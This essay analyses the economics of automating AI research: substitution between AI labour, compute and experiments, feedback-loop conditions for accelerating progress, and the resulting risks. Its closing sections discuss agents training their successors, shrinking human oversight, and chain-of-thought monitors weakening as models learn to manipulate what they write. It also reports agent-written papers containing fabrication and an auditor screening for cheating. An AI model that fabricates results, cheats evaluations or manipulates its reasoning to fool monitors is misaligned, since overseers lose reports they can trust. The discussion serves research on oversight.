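The value of $\sigma$ for AI research is unknown. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median equivalent to about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences in the people on research teams, not their machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

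A real lab has a limited number of agents, and adding more soon brings little benefit. With half the tasks automated and $\sigma$ at 0.61, ten times as much AI labour as human labour raises output 4.3-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 5.5-fold. If the lab kept the ratio at ten and automated 60% of its tasks, output would rise 5.9-fold. A lab with plenty of agents may therefore gain more by building tools that let agents do new tasks than by running more agents.

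### Experiment compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute. Agents might propose a thousand changes to a training method in a day, but that helps little if the lab only has enough chips to test fifty.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute. They reasoned that if a lab buys both as cheaply as possible, its choices reveal $\sigma$:

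$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is experiment compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their pay and $r$ is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over that period, and the labs used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58. If that is correct, labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling.

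However, models grew enormously over the same decade, so a test that was informative about the largest models needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

$T$ is the compute used to train the lab's models, and $x$ reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, $x$ is 1,000. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

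Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A change in that ratio over time would affect the estimates of $\sigma$, though a constant error would not. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which probably explains part of its very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

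The lower estimate matters only if labs need large experiments, which they sometimes do. One researcher interviewed by the research organisation Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) noted that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

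Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be so important. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen for ten years, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good argument against a $\sigma$ of zero but a weaker one against a value such as 0.7, at which the many researchers labs also hired could have made up for the drop in experiments.

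Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for labour and compute in AI research, and the two started with equal weight, unlimited labour could speed up research only about sixfold. Forethought considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks the true one is probably above thirtyfold, partly because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent option. Forethought bases these numbers on reasoning and conversations with researchers, not on measurements.

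Interviews with AI researchers do little to narrow the disputed range for $\sigma$, because their guesses cover most of it. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. In the equal-weight model, a factor of 2 implies a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and a factor of 20 implies about 0.93.

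Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume, as an extreme case, that progress in algorithms depends only on experiment compute. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they project that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They chose the assumption partly because it keeps the model simple. If it were true, a lab should spend any additional money on chips or on tools that save chip time, and almost none on agents that only produce more ideas.

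### Getting more out of the same chips

Labs can save chip time by running smaller experiments. Forethought's interviewees said labs already do this routinely, and that coding time usually limits small experiments more than chips do. Coding agents should therefore help most with them. But testing more ideas at small scale does not help with methods that work only at large scale, unless AI also finds better ways to extrapolate and so raises $x$.

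Forethought also argues that more efficient algorithms relieve the shortage, since doubling efficiency lets a lab run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement makes the largest training runs more effective too, so the lab can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Who is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models well behind the frontier.

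A lab can also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by having AI models plan experiments and interpret the results for eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, with up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the planning and compared the models with the best expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

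On those problems, having the model choose the experiments helped more than doubling the chip time. Research on the largest models may leave less room to improve the choice of experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought many people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could get. But another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better choices could matter a lot.

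Labs can also use revenue from better models to buy more compute, which Cunningham and colleagues note is already happening at individual companies. This is an argument for direct capability work, because a model that customers want can ease a chip shortage that more research agents would make worse. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, and until more are running, much of the compute one lab buys is probably unavailable to its competitors.

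### Agents and experiments compete for chips

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once agents reach expert level at today's running costs. But chips running agents could not run experiments at the same time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and listed the compute needed to run agents among the factors that might prevent automation, particularly if the agents run their own experiments.

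Cheaper agents do not necessarily deserve more chips. Suppose agents do all of a lab's research, and the lab's best split is half its chips for agents and half for experiments. A new model then does the same work with $1/q$ of the chips. If the lab keeps maximising its research output, the new ratio of agent chips to experiment chips is $q^{\sigma-1}$. For agents that become ten times cheaper to run, this gives:

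| $\sigma$ between agents' labour and experiments | Best share of chips for agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.61 | 29% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2.58 | 97% |

The first and last rows roughly match Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of $\sigma$, which imply very different uses of a lab's chips. If labour cannot replace experiments, the lab should use the savings to run more experiments. If labour can easily replace them, nearly all the chips should go to agents.

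Jaffe and Sherburn provide some direct evidence on this trade-off. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough that there may have been no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%, and their other figures suggest this was about $140 a run. Renting the H100 for 38% longer would have cost only $38.

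More thinking was therefore not worth its cost for such small experiments. If the gain were the same for larger ones, the extra thinking would be worth paying for once a run used more than about $370 of chip time. An experiment on a thousand chips uses that much in minutes, so a lab should have its agents think hardest before its largest experiments.

### Research judgement

All eight participants in Owen's interviews expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging. They thought forming hypotheses and analysing results would be harder to automate, because those tasks need deeper reasoning and new ideas. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. Coding agents have improved much faster than the more cautious participants expected, but high-level planning was still a very small part of OpenAI's agent output in August 2026.

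Faster chips do not help an agent that designs poor experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on H100 chips instead of slower A6000s. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that experiment design was the limiting factor.

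The TasteVal results suggest that this limit is loosening quickly, at least for well-defined problems. The best models' efficiency in using chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem to solve, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose which problems are worth solving.

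The models also had weaknesses that could waste a lot of resources in larger projects. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Real research also often lacks a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

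None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the test may have given people little reason to invent anything. The results are therefore weak evidence that models cannot have original ideas, and no evidence that they can.

If judgement is the bottleneck, a lab should spend its next dollar on people with good judgement or on training models to develop it. Experienced researchers help immediately and can choose the problems. Training models takes longer, but a lab can use its records of past experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. A lab can skip an experiment if a model can reliably predict its result.

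### Human review

Suppose a project used to take eight hours of research and two hours of review. If agents do the research at almost no cost and the whole staff moves to reviewing, the lab can complete at most five times as many projects. If the agents' work takes twice as long to check, the limit falls to 2.5 times.

Labs can relax this limit by checking less. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Checking less speeds up research only if the work is sound. Otherwise, people may later have to find errors in work that many other experiments already depend on.

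AI can do some of the reviewing, but it may be too generous. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that two automated reviewers rated agent-written papers more favourably than human reviewers did. The papers also contained substantial fabrication. Jaffe and Sherburn combined AI and human review in TasteVal. An AI auditor checked every submission for cheating, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. This saves a lot of human time, as long as the auditor misses little.

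A lab with a growing queue of unchecked work should spend more on reviewers, automatic tests and tools that make agents' work easier to check, because running more agents would only lengthen the queue.

### Data and calendar time

Chan and colleagues warn that, on current trends, internet data will not grow fast enough after 2028 to sustain AI progress even at today's pace. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for the shortage by attempting problems and learning from which attempts succeed. This also works well for AI research, because agents can test many changes quickly. Biology and robotics are harder because feedback from the physical world is slow and expensive. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that the best use of abundant AI labour might be to build laboratories that provide this feedback faster.

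A data shortage may not slow progress much if better algorithms can learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has come from such improvements. Where a shortage does slow progress, a lab should spend more on collecting data and building environments where models can practise. Agents can help build these environments, but they cannot make up for missing real-world measurements.

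Training also takes time, and the longest runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose each new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. If agents make the research ten times faster, a new model takes 3.3 months instead of six. Even instant research would only halve the time between models. Each model could be a bigger improvement than the last, but the lab would still have to finish training it before using it for research.

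Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time as one of two major obstacles to very rapid progress, along with limited compute for experiments, but describes plausible ways around both. A lab can keep improving a finished model with further training instead of starting again, or use more efficient algorithms to reach the same capability with a shorter run. The lab can also spread a run over more chips, which leaves fewer for experiments and agents. If training time is the bottleneck, money is better spent on these methods than on agents that produce ideas faster than the lab can train models to use them.

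## Whether the gains from automation compound

Chips, judgement and training time limit how much AI agents can add to research at any one moment. But agents also help to build their successors, so a gain this year could lead to another next year. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge a lab's effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Other technologies have similar loops, so the important question for a lab is how strong this one is. Faster computer chips, for example, run better software for designing chips, yet chipmakers have still needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

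### One-time gains, a faster pace and acceleration

Suppose two labs each make one unit of progress a year, and one of them automates its research a year before the other. How much the first lab benefits depends on what automation does afterwards. This table gives its lead in three made-up cases:

| What automation does | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds half a unit of progress once | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
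| Raises the pace to 1.5 units a year for good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the pace by 50% every year | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

If the gain happens only once, the slower lab catches up as soon as it automates, so it loses little by waiting. If the pace rises for good, the slower lab stays half a unit behind. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap from a year's delay grows for as long as the labs compete. The first year looks the same in all three cases, so a lab can't tell from an early speed-up which case it is in. The table also leaves out any copying by the slower lab, which makes going first look better than it usually is.

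A faster pace is hard to maintain because ideas get harder to find. Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ is its improvement per year and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a higher $\beta$ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If a tool doubles research effort once, progress speeds up by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, then gradually slows to its old pace as the lab uses up the easier ideas. In the long run, the lab's algorithms are $2^{\lambda/\beta}$ times as efficient as they would have been, but they no longer improve faster. A single round of automation is therefore closer to a one-time gain spread over several years. Progress stays faster only if research effort keeps growing faster,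 which better models could make possible.

### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or chips. They write $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ for the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$. With $C$ for the capability of the lab's models, self-sustaining acceleration requires

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\substack{\text{response of research}\\ \text{effort to capability}}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\substack{\text{response of capability}\\ \text{to efficiency}}}>1$$

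A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, the better models add to research effort, and the extra effort improves efficiency again. If the product of these three effects is above 1, the original 1% leads to a further gain of more than 1%, and progress accelerates. If the product is below 1, each further gain is smaller than the last. In Jones's model, the return to research is $\lambda/\beta$. When efficiency has been growing steadily, this return also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, a ratio outsiders can try to estimate.

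This condition does not require full automation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because the difficulty of finding ideas could grow faster than the machines improve.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips at leading labs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.

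To estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$ and estimate an elasticity of about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by $6.5\ln 2$, or about 4.5 points.

The remaining term must then be at least $1/(1\times 6.5)$, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15%. At 15% per point, the 4.5 points from doubling efficiency also double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

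The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much with AI, as they said in a survey, the gain per point is $\ln 4/16$, or about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become about 12 times as productive.

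A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress, though the acceleration would not sustain itself. If the gain is 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. As long as the lab keeps adding people and chips, its long-run progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as with the same additions but no loop. If the true uplift is only twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain per point is about 4% and the multiplier is 1.4.

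### How weak the inputs are

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because the studies cover different parts of AI development. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
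| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure used above) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all of AI development) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest growth rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the calculation leaves out the rapid growth in chip time for research agents, because nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs spend on it. Including it would raise the growth of research effort, lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

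The 9% figure is even less certain. Staff probably overestimated their uplift, and their estimates were for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the improvement up to Opus 4.8. Research also needs chips, so a rise in people's output raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

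An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.2 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by 3.3. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

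They also suggest estimating the response of research effort from a lab's budget. If a lab buys its research as cheaply as possible, the response equals $\gamma S_K$, where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes to inference compute for agents and $\gamma$ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Estimates of $\gamma$ from data that predate coding agents range from 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. To reach 15% per point, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running agents, and at the lower value of $\gamma$ even the entire budget would fall just short. A lab that spends 10% gets only 1.5% to 3% per point. The formula therefore gives another reason to expect a weak loop at a lab that spends little on agents.

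### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single measure of research effort treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students could be expected to do the research of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Under this definition, doing an automated task better counts as an increase in efficiency.

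For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, both kinds of improvement must be fast enough:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

The efficiency return, $r_E$, is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\nu$, divided by the growth rate of research effort, $g_R$. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07.

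Since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, Tadepalli estimates the capability return, $r_C$, from the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. This length grew at a rate $g_h$ of 1.93 a year, doubling every 131 days. The share of this growth that came from better software rather than more chips, $s$, is 0.46. The constant $k$ describes how working time is spread across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 means each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These values give a capability return of 3.45 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.61.

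| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. That figure depends on which ranges Tadepalli chose and on whether the model is right, so it is not the probability that acceleration will happen. Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is usually the obstacle. It had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

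Neither kind of improvement can replace the other. Partial automation limits the gains from efficiency alone. If agents can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output at most 5.9-fold.

Teaching agents to do more tasks speeds up research only while there is enough AI labour to do them. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips to run agents that do as much work as 1,000 more. However many tasks the agents learn to do, the lab's output can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, or 11 times what it would produce without agents. The lab would reach this limit once agents could do 91% of the tasks. Automating more tasks after that would divide the same chips among more tasks without raising output. To keep accelerating, the lab would need both new tasks for agents and a growing supply of AI labour.

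These inputs are also weak. Tadepalli's four sources give estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. If experiment compute counts as research effort, $g_R$ rises to about 1.15 and the efficiency return falls to 0.8. The estimate of $k$ comes from only 15 METR test tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would cut the capability return to about 1.4.

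The two papers address different questions, so their seemingly opposed conclusions can both be true. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly the loop has worked since coding agents appeared. Tadepalli estimates whether progress would eventually accelerate if past trends in automation continued. The loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later, as agents take over more of the research.

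### What happens after full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought start from the point where AI can do all AI research. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI is efficient enough that the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

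Eth and Davidson summarise this with $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. They start from studies of related fields, with central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They then raise the estimate for improvements made after a model's main training and for new capabilities that efficiency data miss, perhaps doubling it each time. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement. Computing power was also growing in the fields they studied, and they acknowledge that $r$ could be much lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

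*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, builds on this work by modelling the initial speed-up and how far software can improve. According to Tadepalli, its central estimate of $r$ is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That estimate is close to Tadepalli's own efficiency return, and both ranges include 1. The main difference is that Eth and Davidson assume full automation from the start, while Tadepalli also requires the remaining human tasks to shrink fast enough.

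Progress could be fast at first even if each doubling took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software initially doubled in a month and $r$ were 0.7, AI would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including gains from more chips. A lab planning only a year ahead might therefore gain a lot from full automation even if the feedback loop later weakened. If $r$ were 3, progress would accelerate, and the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

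These accelerating models eventually predict infinite progress in a finite time, which nobody expects to happen. In the toy example this happens after eight months, with the twentieth doubling taking about six hours. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop falls towards zero. If each trip takes at least a month, progress can still accelerate very quickly, but it stays finite. Training time therefore affects whether the models predict infinite progress, as well as how fast progress accelerates. Ord also notes that such models include cheaper AI labour but not gains in intelligence, so they may underestimate what is possible.

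More chips could strengthen the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model research in other industries and the extra income that pays for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

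Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes a similar case in words. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to work more slowly, which would make them less useful to a lab with a short horizon. They also report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

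### Why the loop may stall or stay narrow

AI is likely to improve some parts of model development much faster than others, which could produce a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose training a model takes 100 hours of chip time, split evenly between two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 hours, but making it infinitely efficient would save only five more. At first, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement adds only 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress would then stall unless AI started to improve the other process.

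A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve, as with a kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed. A very rough comparison suggests that AI's learning algorithms as a whole could have much more room. Eth and Davidson estimate that a person learns from birth to adulthood with about $10^{24}$ brain operations, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used almost 100 times as many.

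Some algorithms help only when a lab trains larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms make the model more capable until $A$ reaches $T$, and after that they are useless without more training compute. In one study that Tadepalli uses, algorithms became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. If that were the only progress that counted, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the loop would be far too weak.

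That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs while the supply of chips was growing fast. If chips became scarce, people and agents could start looking for such algorithms. There is little evidence yet on how much they would find.

The loop could also speed up AI research without making AI much better at other work. The loop depends on what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as writing faster code, which agents can practise because a computer can check the result. Broad capabilities, which matter more to the wider economy, may depend on data that are slow to collect. Models could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while their legal or medical advice improved at its usual pace. But an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models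 to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### What this implies for a lab's split

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Tadepalli models the choice between research automation and direct capability work, so any advice for a lab has to be inferred from their results. A stronger feedback loop may favour direct capability work as well as building research tools, because the loop runs through better models and both kinds of work produce them.

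The simple model of tool-building can show how much this matters. In that model, research productivity grows at a rate $k$ if the whole lab builds tools. Now suppose that it also grows at a rate $j$ if the whole lab does direct work, because better models are better researchers. With a share $s$ of effort on tools, productivity grows at the rate $ks+j(1-s)$. The lab should then build tools only when the time left before its horizon is longer than

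$$\frac{1}{j}\ln\frac{k}{k-j}$$

With $k=0.5$ a year and $j$ close to zero, this is two years, as before. With $j=0.25$ it is 2.8 years, and with $j=0.4$ it is four. If $j$ is at least as large as $k$, the lab should never build separate tools, because direct work improves research at least as quickly and also produces progress now.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues allows a rough estimate of $j$. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, ECI rises by about 7 points. If each point adds 4% to 9% to research effort, $j$ would be about 0.3 to 0.6. A lab with a three-year horizon would then need a $k$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 to justify building tools, compared with 0.33 if direct work did not help research. These values of $j$ may be too high, because growing staff and chip supplies also contributed to the progress. A lab whose $k$ is below that threshold still needs to build some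 tools to connect new models to its own systems.

Tadepalli's results suggest that making a model cheaper to run serves both purposes. It is direct capability work, and it also increases the supply of AI labour, which is the more likely limit on acceleration in the long run. But a lab that already has plenty of agents may gain more in the next year by extending the range of tasks they can do.

The possibility of acceleration still gives a lab some reason to automate early. In the example with two labs, a 10% chance of acceleration and a 90% chance of a one-time gain would give the first lab an average lead of 0.66 units after five years, compared with 0.5 units from a guaranteed permanent speed-up. But nearly all of the 0.66 units comes from the case where acceleration continues uninterrupted for five years and the other lab cannot copy it. A lab that must show results within a year or two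 should give that possibility little weight.

If gains from automation compound only in the areas where agents improve fastest, labs would have a reason to do some direct work on models in other areas. If most of a lab's customers want help with medicine or law, faster progress in coding will not automatically give them a better product. The lab would still have to pay for data and expert feedback in those fields, and agents might not make either much cheaper.

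## The risks of each kind of work and who bears them

A lab that divides its research effort by comparing only costs and progress leaves out harm to people who have no say in the decision. Automating AI research and improving models directly can both cause such harm, but not always in the same way.

### Shared risks and added risks

A more capable model brings some risks whether people or AI agents did the research behind it. Criminals can misuse it, it can make expensive mistakes, and it can do work that people now do for a living. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of defensive use, and the same skill would be useful to an attacker.

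Automation adds risks that come from how a lab does its research. According to Fist and colleagues, these risks arise because dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner and people may have less oversight of the work.

| Risk | Who bears most of it | What research automation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as attacks on computer systems | Victims, and everyone who has to build defences | Defenders have less time between models |
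| Accidents | Customers and bystanders | Fewer people understand how the lab trained the model |
| Job losses | Workers whose tasks the model can do | Workers and governments have less time to adapt |
| Loss of control inside a lab | Potentially everyone | Agents help to train and test their successors |
| Concentration of power | Rival firms, customers and citizens | A lab's internal models get further ahead of public ones |

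Suppose defenders need six months to prepare for each new model and can prepare for only one at a time. If a model comes out every six months, the defences against each one are ready when the next appears. If a model comes out every three months, the delay grows by three months with each model, and the defences against the fourth are ready 15 months after its release. AI can also speed up some parts of defence, but not all. Anthropic says defenders now find software flaws faster than they can fix them. Fist and colleagues think preparing for engineered viruses would be much harder than fixing software.

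The gap between internal and public models also grows with the pace of progress. If a lab uses each model for four months before releasing it and improves its models by 12 points a year on some scale, its staff are 4 points ahead of the public. If the pace doubles, they are 8 points ahead. The lab also has a stronger reason to delay releases, because chips that serve customers can't run research agents. Fist and colleagues worry that a company could use such a lead to gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations, though they call these risks speculative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, recommends that developers of highly automated research guard against misuse by their own staff, including the chief executive.

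### Whether automation is riskier for the same progress

Suppose two labs improve their models by the same amount this year. One does it through direct work by people, and the other by automating its research. The argument that the second lab creates more risk has four premises:

1. The automated lab will progress faster in later years.
2. Faster progress makes serious harm more likely, because people have less time to respond.
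3. People at the automated lab see and understand less of its research.
4. Agents speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

Automating AI development may not make progress accelerate, since the feedback loop from better models to faster research may be too weak to sustain itself. If automation brings only a one-time gain, an automated lab and a human-led lab will progress at the same pace again after the first year or so. The human-led lab could also automate later, using the better model it has just built. The expected extra risk from automation is therefore proportional to how likely a lasting speed-up is.

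One objection to the second premise is that direct work eventually reaches the same dangerous capabilities. Whether the delay helps depends on what people do with it. Suppose a defence takes three years to build. If work on it starts now, the public is exposed for one year if the dangerous capability arrives in two years, and not at all if it arrives in four. If nobody starts until the capability appears, the public is exposed for three years in both cases. A delay also does harm by postponing benefits such as new medical treatments, even when people use the time well.

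*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much research people would have to oversee. If 10,000 agents each produce 1,000 tokens a second, they write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000 of that output. If the number of agents grows as fast as the world's supply of AI computing power, that share would fall to about one part in a million after four years.

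This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because nobody has to read everything, just as the head of a laboratory with a thousand scientists doesn't read all their notes. People can check the final results, and automated monitors can flag whatever looks suspicious. Lermen replies that people tend to stop checking a system that usually works, and that the monitors may become less reliable. Many of them read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this method is becoming steadily less reliable, partly because newer models can manipulate what they write.

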